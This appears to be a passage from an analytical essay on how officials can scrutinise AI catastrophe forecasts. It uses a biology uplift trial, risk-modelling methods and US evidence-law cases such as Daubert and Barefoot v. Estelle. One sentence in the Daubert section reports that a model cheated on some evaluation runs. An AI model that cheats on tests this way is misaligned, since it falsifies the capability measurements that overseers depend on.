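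The median also doesn't show how far apart the forecasters are. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Five years without the forecast event would fit all of these estimates almost equally well.

### The trial with novices

Because the outcome is uninformative, researchers have tried to measure one of the steps that lead to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks they attempted tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. The researchers chose in advance, as their main result, the share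 of people who completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results came out, the median forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey were 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters were closest, with 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so this ranking may partly be luck, but knowing virology didn't guarantee a good forecast of what beginners would manage.

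The trial cannot rule out that AI helps, because too few people succeeded to make it a strong test. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

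The result also dates from mid-2025, so it can neither confirm nor refute a forecast about later models. A co-author notes in a commentary for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial and that it addressed only one route to harm, a novice learning laboratory skills. The organizers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

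The forecasters treated the trial's results as modest evidence. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%. It is useful to ask any forecaster how a different result would change their estimate, because they then have to answer before anyone has an interest in explaining that result away.

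They expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions could be checked in principle, but in a group of 77 they amount to about five and eight people, so a repeat would need a much larger group to tell them apart.

Whether AI appears to help novices with biology depends heavily on what a study measures. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and university researchers, gave novices biological tasks that they could do on a computer. Novices with AI consistently outperformed those who had only internet search, and on several tests they beat trained experts. An official who hears that AI does or doesn't help novices should ask whether the study tested hands-on laboratory work or only tasks on a computer.

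Developers have made their own judgments about newer models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Neither judgment gives the probability of an epidemic. That risk also depends on how many people try to cause one and how capable they are, so it can stay low after a model crosses a threshold or rise without a new model.

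### How a risk model produces a number

To get from ability to expected harm, somebody has to estimate the steps in between. At the research group SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step procedure for doing this, which they developed mainly on cyberattacks. They choose representative scenarios, break each into quantities that somebody can estimate, and estimate those quantities for a world without AI. Next they pick measurements, usually test scores, that indicate how much AI might help, and ask experts how each quantity would change. Finally they combine everything into a total. The underlying formula is:

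expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented case of extortion by criminal hackers, 20 groups without AI each make five attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is 100 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $10 million a year.

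With AI, the experts expect 30 groups instead of 20, eight attempts each instead of five, success rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and damage of $2.5 million. No input has risen by more than 60%, but the total has risen sevenfold, to 30 × 8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $2.5 million = $72 million. Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts have overestimated each of the six inputs by 20%, the total will be about three times too high.

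The forecast depends mostly on the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues show them a task from a test and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to build a certain kind of malware if this were the hardest task its AI could solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. A computer then draws a value for every input from these ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a range of totals with probabilities, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage will exceed $200 million". This range reflects how unsure the experts feel about the inputs, but not the possibility that everyone overlooked a step.

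As a check, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities from a model without AI. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that a competent reviewer can spot planted errors, but the test involved only one reviewer in one field, and it can't show that the other nine figures were right.

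Murray is also among the authors of a frank list of the method's weaknesses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and described these problems:

- There are no outcomes to compare with. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and few good records exist of near misses.
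- Most models treat their inputs as independent, rarely with any justification, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.
- Results can be unstable. When data are poor, a small change in an assumption may produce a very different total.
- A model covers only the scenarios that its builders chose, so its total may be a lower bound. A regulator who has to decide whether a system is safe enough needs an upper one.
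- Most models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defense, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting.
- Some modelers, including Murray and colleagues, use AI systems to stand in for scarce experts. That is circular, since the same kind of system is supplying the estimate and posing the risk.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve it. Participants in the workshop worried that a very detailed model gives a false sense of accuracy when nobody has data for the details.

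Murray and colleagues see biological weapons as a partial exception to the lack of outcomes to check forecasts against, because the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, since fifty years without an attack would rule out only yearly risks above about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, four times the higher figure in the 2025 study. We could also learn little from those years about a future in which attackers have better AI.

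Jackson and colleagues suggest partial remedies. Modelers can run sensitivity analyses, compare individual steps with trials like Hong's, and record every assumption so that somebody notices when it stops being true. Several teams can also model the same risk with different structures. Even if their totals differ widely, the teams may still agree on which safeguard would reduce the harm most, which is all a regulator needs to know for many decisions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a model of deaths from lone attackers, presents the author's estimates beside those of six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work. This practice is worth copying because it lets readers see how much the estimates differ.

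### Published probabilities of catastrophe

The best-known figures are for larger disasters, and most don't come from a model. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at 25%. An interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hates the term, and his reported answer doesn't specify an event or a date.

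A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited that article for a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades. The institute specializes in precise forecasting questions, yet its paper added a specific event and a deadline to Amodei's vague answer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) kept Amodei's words but listed them alongside AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate for human extinction, which invites readers to compare the two.

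The Forecasting Research Institute asks its own panel of AI experts more precise questions. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The study that polled 272 specialists on 24 areas of AI risk used "catastrophic" much more broadly, to mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026).

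| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| 272 specialists | A "catastrophic" outcome, if nobody acts to reduce the risk | Five years | At least 10% in each of 18 areas |
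| Amodei | AI goes "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the panel's catastrophe would kill about 800 times as many people as the 272 specialists' minimum. That explains much of the gap between 0.3% and 10%, but probably not all of it. The panel thought that if the smaller event in the table ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by one quarter gives roughly a 15% chance of that event by 2031. For each of 18 areas, the 272 specialists gave a minimum probability almost that high, mostly for more severe outcomes. They were assuming that nobody would act, and the areas overlap, but the two groups do seem to disagree about the risks themselves as well as about definitions.

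Some of this disagreement may reflect how dangerous forecasters think the world is in general, rather than their views about AI. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biology and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The forecasts also depend on the assumed pace of AI progress. The panel's median for 2030 was 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute summarized the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. An official who reads a single figure should ask which pace of progress it assumes and request the question exactly as the respondents saw it. The institute once had to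 revise its introduction to this panel because it had misreported how it framed a question. Titotal, the physicist who criticized the *AI 2027* model, wrote a full account of the error.

### AIRO and the limits of a good record

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts made by AI systems. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes weekly runs in which each system searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family, and publishes the median of their answers.

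In the first run, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The four answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO also covers smaller harms, but those figures aren't forecasts of deaths alone, since economic damage can meet the same thresholds.

A reader who knows nothing about AI can still question these numbers. If the risk is 0.01% for the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, the remaining 0.46% falls in a little over three years, or about 0.14% a year. That is about fourteen times the first year's risk. There may be good reasons for the increase, and the reader can look for them in the models' written explanations.

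Four models also provide fewer than four independent forecasts. Two of the first four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them can look up the same published forecasts, including the expert panel's. Agreement between AIRO and human experts would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

The institute's main argument for trusting AIRO is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The result is impressive for questions that resolve soon and concern events that often happen. It is much weaker evidence that a 0.3% forecast is accurate. If a forecaster gives 0.3% to each of 100 unrelated events and the true figure is 1.5%, there is a 22% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster looks faultless. With 1,000 events the error would be obvious, because about 15 would happen instead of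 three. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about disasters without precedent. Rare events with long records, such as airliner crashes, have base rates that a forecaster can look up, so they are a poor test of forecasting disasters that have none.

Parry and colleagues examined whether the people who did best on the checkable questions answered the uncheckable one differently. The 15 respondents who had best predicted the laboratory trial had a median forecast of 0.18% for an outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. That difference is small, given that the middle half of all the answers spanned a factor of 200.

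## Daubert: how US courts test an expert's method

When US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert, they judge the expert's method by rules that come mainly from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a lawsuit over a morning sickness drug that reached the Supreme Court in 1993. The judges in the case knew about as much about epidemiology as most officials know about AI. They decided it without working out for themselves whether the drug caused birth defects, relying instead on points that take very little science to understand.

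### The Bendectin lawsuits

About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took Bendectin between 1957 and 1982. Up to one child in a thousand has a limb reduction defect, meaning an arm, leg, finger or toe that did not fully develop, whether or not the mother took any drug. Thousands of women who took Bendectin would therefore have had an affected child even if the drug caused no defects.

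The families of two such children sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none found that the drug caused birth defects. Some of the plaintiffs' eight experts relied on animal tests, or on the chemical similarity between Bendectin and other suspect drugs. Others had reanalyzed the data from published studies and reported a statistical link that the original researchers had not found, but they had never published their reanalyses. Gross's *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence* describes this as, on its face, about as easy a case as the Supreme Court gets.

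Many similar lawsuits were under way, often with the same witnesses. In *Turpin*, a 1992 Bendectin decision, the judges compared the experts to an orchestra that plays the same repertoire in different halls. They found only one reported case in which a finding that the drug caused the injury was ultimately upheld.

The lower courts in *Daubert* ruled for Merrell Dow under a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case, a murder defendant tried to present the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court excluded the results because the technique had not yet gained general acceptance in its field. A judge who applies *Frye* has to find out what specialists think of a method but doesn't have to evaluate the method. The plaintiffs in *Daubert* lost because specialists had not accepted the unpublished reanalysis.

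The Supreme Court reversed that decision. All nine justices agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had replaced *Frye*. Rule 702 let experts testify about "scientific knowledge", and seven justices concluded that the trial judge must decide whether testimony qualifies as such and whether it fits the question in dispute. Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, feared that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The majority had relied on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. Rehnquist admitted that he did not know what this meant and suspected that some judges wouldn't either.

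### The five factors and a forecast for 2029

The Court listed five considerations but declined to make them a checklist. We can apply them to the fictional consultants who gave a 30% chance that AI agents would cause a blackout by the end of 2029.

A judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's theory and whether anyone has. Nobody can test a forecast for 2029 in 2026, but the consultants can test parts of it. They can back-test their curve by running it on older data and comparing its output with what happened. Given only the scores for 2024 and 2025, their doubling rule predicts 40% for 2026, which is what the agents scored. The rival S-shaped curve predicts 36%, which is also close. The two curves' predictions for 2027 differ by 19 points, so passing this back-test is weak support for either. Nobody has tested the consultants' estimate that an attack has a 40% chance of succeeding.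 The consultants could do so by letting agents attack a replica of a grid control system while a security team defends it.

The Court valued peer review and publication because they give critics a chance to find mistakes. Few AI forecasts appear in journals, and journal review can easily take longer than the few months between the AI Futures Project's revisions. An official can instead ask whether capable people with no stake in the answer had enough material to find a fault. The *AI 2027* model does well here because its authors released their code and outsiders found real problems. METR's assessment of Anthropic does worse because outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence or check how METR weighed it.

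The known or potential error rate is the hardest factor to apply. Researchers can test a lie detector on a thousand people, knowing which ones are lying, and count the wrong results. The blackout will either happen by the deadline or not, and a single outcome can't give an error rate. The closest substitute is the forecasters' record on other questions, such as how often the result fell inside their stated ranges. The forecasters may also have error rates for individual steps, such as how often agents that did well in exercises failed to break into a defended network.

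An official who obtained an error rate would still have to decide how much error to tolerate. Judge Alex Kozinski raised this problem when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court (*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1995). He also thought it made little sense to ask about testing or error rates when experts had only reinterpreted other people's studies. Much AI forecasting is work of this kind, since forecasters mostly extend measurements by METR and others.

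Judges also look for standards that control how practitioners apply a technique, and this factor applies to forecasts almost unchanged. The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on the rule for counting runs in which the model cheated, so an analyst with no written rule could pick whichever figure suited their argument. Kokotajlo also changed a forecast by lowering the time horizon he required of an automated coder. Officials can ask for the written procedure, the date the forecasters adopted it, and a list of every departure from it.

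General acceptance, which was the whole of the *Frye* test, is now one of the five *Daubert* factors. For a forecast, it is best to consider the acceptance of each part separately. Many researchers use METR's time horizons, but they don't necessarily accept a date for automated AI research calculated from those horizons.

The Court's list leaves out disclosure because other rules already require it. In federal civil cases, an expert hired by a party must normally submit a written report with every opinion, the reasons for it, the data considered, the expert's recent testimony in other cases and the expert's fee. A legislative committee could ask the same of any forecaster who testifies before it, and could notice a missing section without technical knowledge.

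### Research made for a lawsuit

The Ninth Circuit applied the new test in January 1995. Judge Kozinski wrote that the judges were "largely untrained in science" and no match for the witnesses, but had to settle disputes among respected scientists about what counts as good science. The court avoided much of this difficulty by examining the experts' basis for their statements, starting with when and why they did the research.

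Before being hired for this or related lawsuits, none of the plaintiffs' experts had studied whether Bendectin causes limb defects. Kozinski gave three reasons to put more trust in research that predates a dispute. Experts who wrote up their findings before being hired have less room to adjust them to suit a client. Independent research usually has to meet outside standards to attract funding. And only a limited number of scientists work on any narrow subject, which limits how long a party can search for a convenient opinion. Kozinski made an exception for fingerprinting and other forensic sciences that exist largely for use in court. Judges have admitted several methods from these fields without proof that they work.

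Experts without independent research could still point to peer review. None of these experts had published their work on Bendectin in more than a decade of lawsuits over the drug, although one had written 125 scientific papers. Failing that, experts could explain exactly how they had reached their conclusions and cite an objective source, such as a journal article, to show that at least a recognized minority of scientists uses the same method. These experts had supplied only their qualifications, conclusions and assurances.

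Kozinski's distrust of made-to-order research is harder to apply to AI forecasts. The consultants produced theirs to order, but for a ministry rather than a litigant. Other forecasters hope to change policy, and may publish out of conviction, without a fee. The field is also so young that little research predates the policy debate. But Kozinski did not automatically reject made-to-order research. He demanded other proof, and an official can do the same. The official can also ask whether the forecasters used the same method, with the same settings, before anyone wanted this particular answer.

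### Why the risk had to double

The court might have let most of the experts try again to explain their methods, since they had prepared their statements while *Frye* was still the law. It ended the case because their conclusions, even if sound, did not fit the legal question. California law required the plaintiffs to show that Bendectin more likely than not caused their birth defects. All but one of the experts would say only that the drug was "capable of causing" such defects. The other said outright that it had caused the plaintiffs' defects, but gave no scientific basis.

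The court turned "more likely than not" into a number by using relative risk (RR), which is the rate of a condition among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not. If the exposure simply adds cases to those that would have happened anyway, then:

chance that the exposure caused a given case = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that limb defects affect 1 in 1,000 children whose mothers did not take the drug and 3 in 1,000 children whose mothers did. The relative risk is 3. Of every three affected children whose mothers took the drug, one would have been affected anyway, so the chance that the drug caused a given case is (3 − 1) / 3, or 67%. With a relative risk of 1.5 the chance is 33%, and with 2 it is exactly 50%. The plaintiffs therefore needed a relative risk above 2, and none of their statistical experts claimed one.

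To fix this, the experts would have had to change their conclusions, not just explain them better. Kozinski held that tailoring conclusions at that stage would itself show that the experts had not reached them scientifically. Merrell Dow won the case. It had withdrawn Bendectin in 1983, and in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a drug with the same two active ingredients for the same use.

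The threshold has weaknesses that Kozinski partly acknowledged. A study with a relative risk below 2 may still help a plaintiff who can rule out some of the other causes. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have shown that the formula can understate the chance of causation, because an exposure may bring on some cases earlier instead of only adding new ones. And if a drug raises a risk without doubling it, the people it injures cannot recover anything if statistics are their only evidence. With a relative risk of 1.5, a background rate of 1 in 1,000 and 17.5 million users, such a drug would cause about 8,750 birth defects.

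A regulator deciding whether to allow the drug should care a great deal about those 8,750 children. The threshold determines who must pay for a past injury, and it is a poor guide to whether a risk is worth preventing. In the laboratory trial with novices, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. By the formula, there is only about a 29% chance that a given success was due to AI, which is too low for a lawsuit, but the increase could still matter to a government if many people were trying. The specialists who raised their yearly estimate for a deadly epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% implied a relative risk of 5. If both figures were right, 80% of such epidemics would be due to the advance in AI by the same formula. That is well above the court's threshold, even though an epidemic would remain unlikely in any one year.

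### From the data to the conclusion

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to examine an expert's method, not the conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it acknowledged that the two are not entirely distinct. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the equipment he repaired. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumors after receiving massive doses, but Joiner was an adult with far lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. They also cited four studies of people, none of which established PCBs as a cause of lung cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

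This is probably the most useful idea in the case law for someone reading an AI forecast. The consultants' data are scores on hacking exercises, but their conclusion is about blackouts. An official can follow the argument from one to the other and mark where the data stop and only the expert's word remains. In this forecast, only the consultants' word supports the 75% chance that criminals try and the 40% chance that they succeed.

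*Joiner* also held that appeals courts may overturn a trial judge's decision about an expert only for abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same testimony, and both decisions may stand. In *From Barefoot to Daubert to Joiner*, Michael Gottesman, who argued *Daubert* for the plaintiffs, calls the Court's course over fifteen years "erratic" because it went from having no reliability threshold to a test of good science and then to broad discretion for each judge.

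In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court considered experts who rely more on experience than on science. A minivan tire had blown out and a passenger had died. The plaintiffs' expert looked for four signs that the owner had mistreated the tire, and blamed a manufacturing defect because he did not find at least two of them. The tire was badly worn, he couldn't say whether it had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000, and there was no evidence that anyone else in the industry used his two-sign rule. The Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, and that an expert must be as rigorous in court as in ordinary professional work. Forecasters who call their number a judgment and not a scientific result would therefore still have to explain it, perhaps by describing what they looked at, how they weighed it, and how similar judgments have turned out.

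Many judges applied these decisions loosely. When a party pointed out a flaw in an expert's data or reasoning, the judge would let the jury decide how much it mattered. A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop this. It states that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the rule was amended because many courts had treated those requirements as questions about the weight of the evidence, even though they determine whether the jury hears the testimony at all.

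The amendment also requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method, so experts may not claim more than their method supports. METR's data can support two dates, about a year apart, for when AI will be able to do month-long tasks, depending on which doubling time is used. A witness who gave only the earlier date would overstate the result, even if every measurement behind it was sound.

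### Cheng's consensus rule

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks courts should stop judging methods. His article *The Consensus Rule* (2022) argues that *Daubert* has judges and jurors answer scientific questions they are not competent to answer. Under Cheng's rule, a jury would decide whether the relevant experts believe that Bendectin causes birth defects, not whether it does. Witnesses would describe the state of opinion in their field, and lay people would have to understand the experts but not the chemistry. *Frye* also deferred to specialists, but only about whether the jury could hear the evidence. The jurors could then disagree with the whole field, which Cheng's rule would not allow.

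The rule would have settled the Bendectin cases quickly, since hardly any scientists outside the lawsuits thought the drug caused limb defects. But Merrell Dow won under both *Frye* and *Daubert* too, so we can't tell from the case which test is best.

Cheng's position is reasonable even though a field can be wrong, because a lay jury cannot reliably tell when it is and may do worse by departing from the experts. A harder problem is deciding who belongs to the expert community. If only the people who practice a technique count, a worthless technique can have unanimous support. Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller had already raised an objection of principle in a 1993 article. They favored educating jurors over having them defer to experts, because jurors who merely defer are no longer reasoning about the facts for themselves.

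Expert opinion on AI is far more divided than it was on Bendectin. In the second survey on biological risk, even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. The answer also depends on who counts as the relevant community. On biological risk, that could be superforecasters, machine-learning researchers or biosecurity specialists, and many of the best-informed people work for the companies a regulator would oversee.

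When experts disagree, a court can use the burden of proof to decide. A plaintiff who must show that experts share a view loses if they don't. A regulator who copied this rule would treat disagreement about a danger as a reason to do nothing. If the law instead made developers show that experts consider a system safe, the same disagreement would keep the system off the market. Either way, the outcome would depend mainly on how legislators had assigned the burden.

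Cheng's question is more useful for the parts of a forecast than for the whole. Experts who disagree about catastrophe may well agree that test scores are rising quickly, or that METR's original tasks cannot measure horizons above 16 hours. A regulator can accept such points without examining them and spend its time on the assumptions experts dispute. Asking each side for its full range of estimates also helps, because the regulator doesn't have to decide who is right if a policy makes sense at both the lowest and highest estimates.

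### Rule 707 and forecasts made by machines

*Daubert* and Rule 702 apply to expert witnesses, but a party can present an AI system's output without calling one. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An official at a hearing could read out a probability from AIRO, the dashboard of AI-generated risk forecasts, in much the same way.

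In August 2025, the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. A machine's output would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony from a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports that the proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

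The committee decided on May 7, 2026 not to move the rule forward. It rewrote the text and planned to consult technology specialists at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether a rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Until a rule exists, judges can apply Rule 702 when an expert vouches for an AI system's output, but they have no clear equivalent for output that no expert vouches for.

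The rewritten draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. Furman includes the committee's draft explanatory note, which lists factors for judges to consider, several of which apply directly to AIRO. One is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case at hand. The evidence that AIRO's AI models forecast well comes from questions that resolve soon, which are not similar to predicting a catastrophe by 2050. Another is whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system. The Forecasting Research Institute is independent of the companies that make the models, but it runs both the dashboard and the test that supports it. A third is whether somebody can reproduce the output,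 which is difficult when the models search a web that changes from week to week.

The draft note advises judges to exclude a system's answer in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation shows that errors are rare. AIRO might eventually meet that condition for forecasts of common events in the coming year, once enough of them have resolved, but not for forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe.

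## Barefoot v. Estelle: predictions of violence admitted despite their error rate

Ten years before *Daubert*, the Supreme Court ruled that a jury could hear psychiatrists predict that a convicted murderer would be violent again. The American Psychiatric Association had told the justices that such predictions were wrong about two times in three, but the Court trusted cross-examination to expose the testimony's weaknesses. Researchers later tracked other prisoners who had been the subject of the same prediction.

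### Two psychiatrists and a hypothetical question

In November 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the same jurors then had to decide whether there was "a probability" that he would commit further violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. A death sentence was mandatory if they agreed beyond a reasonable doubt that there was such a probability and that the killing was deliberate. The statute did not specify how probable the future violence had to be, how soon it had to occur or how serious it had to be.

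Barefoot had four earlier nonviolent convictions, two for drugs and two for illegally possessing firearms. He had also escaped from a New Mexico jail, where he faced charges of statutory rape and of restraining a child. Witnesses from five states said he had a bad reputation. Testimony from two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, took up more than half of the hearing. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to.

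The prosecutor asked each psychiatrist a hypothetical question describing Barefoot's history and crime. Holbrook diagnosed Barefoot as a "criminal sociopath" and predicted violence "within reasonable psychiatric certainty". Grigson rated him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths and called the chance of further violence "one hundred percent and absolute". Both said their predictions held inside prison as well as outside.

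Barefoot's lawyer asked the two psychiatrists, Holbrook and Grigson, about studies that had found predictions of violence unreliable. Holbrook knew many of the studies and disagreed with them. Grigson said he was unfamiliar with most of them. He also said that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions, and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The defense called no expert of its own, and the jury chose the death penalty after an hour.

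Grigson had misstated the association's position. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the association filed a brief supporting Barefoot, in which it called the unreliability of long-term predictions of violence "an established fact within the profession". Its best estimate was that two out of three such predictions were wrong. It said psychiatric training didn't improve them, since a layperson with the relevant statistics could do at least as well, and that psychiatrists tended to predict too much violence. The association also considered it unethical to give a professional opinion on someone without examining them.

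### The majority and the dissent

The Court ruled against Barefoot six to three. Justice Byron White's majority opinion is strongest where it argues that the law cannot avoid forecasting. Judges predict behavior when they set bail, parole boards do so when they release prisoners, and courts rely on psychiatrists when they commit dangerous patients to hospitals. The Court had already allowed juries to consider future danger in capital cases. If jurors can make this forecast unaided, White reasoned, it makes little sense to bar psychiatrists in particular from offering an opinion. He also had to decide only whether the Constitution prohibited the testimony, not whether it was good evidence.

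White did not dispute the error rate. He pointed out that John Monahan, the leading researcher on the subject, had come to think prediction might be possible in some circumstances. The association claimed only that psychiatrists were wrong most of the time, not always, and White trusted the lawyers on both sides to help the jury tell good predictions from bad. He also thought experts who claimed certainty were easier to discredit. At a later hearing, a psychiatrist had testified that his hospital would throw out any doctor who claimed to be 100% sure without examining the patient. Barefoot's lawyers could have called a similar witness at trial, though Texas offered poor defendants only $500 for investigation and experts.

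Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that the other uses of prediction were different. Emergency commitment depends on short-term predictions, which are considerably more accurate, and doctors can change their minds as they watch the patient, whereas an execution is irreversible. A lower court had been reassured by evidence that predictions improve when someone has a pattern of repeated assaults, but Blackmun found no credible evidence of such a pattern in Barefoot's past.

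Justice Blackmun's best argument in dissent was that cross-examination was likely to fail because a lawyer can challenge a measurement or a calculation, but an intuitive judgment contains neither. A rival expert is only a partial remedy, because an honest one can say only that nobody knows whether the defendant will be violent. Jurors must give an answer, so they will be tempted to side with the witness who offers one. Grigson, a psychiatrist who testified for the prosecution, had told a magazine in 1978 that any man off the street would reach the same conclusions, but that jurors "feel a little better when a psychiatrist says it". A legislative committee faces a similar temptation when one witness gives a firm date for an AI disaster and another says that the evidence supports no date.

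Blackmun later wrote the majority opinion in *Daubert*. That decision did not overrule *Barefoot*, because it interpreted the Federal Rules of Evidence, not the Constitution, and many courts do not apply the *Daubert* factors at sentencing.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Blackmun also quoted a complaint that these predictions were less accurate than the flip of a coin. This part of the dissent is less convincing because a high share of wrong predictions doesn't by itself show that a method is worthless.

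Suppose that 50 of 1,000 convicted people will be violent, and that a prediction method correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The method classifies 80% of each group correctly, but only 40 of the 230 people it flags (17%) are violent. Peaceful people outnumber violent ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false positives than there are violent people.

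A coin toss would do worse. It would flag about 500 people, of whom 25, or 5%, would be violent. The invented method is wrong about most of the people it flags, but those people are still more than three times as likely as average to be violent.

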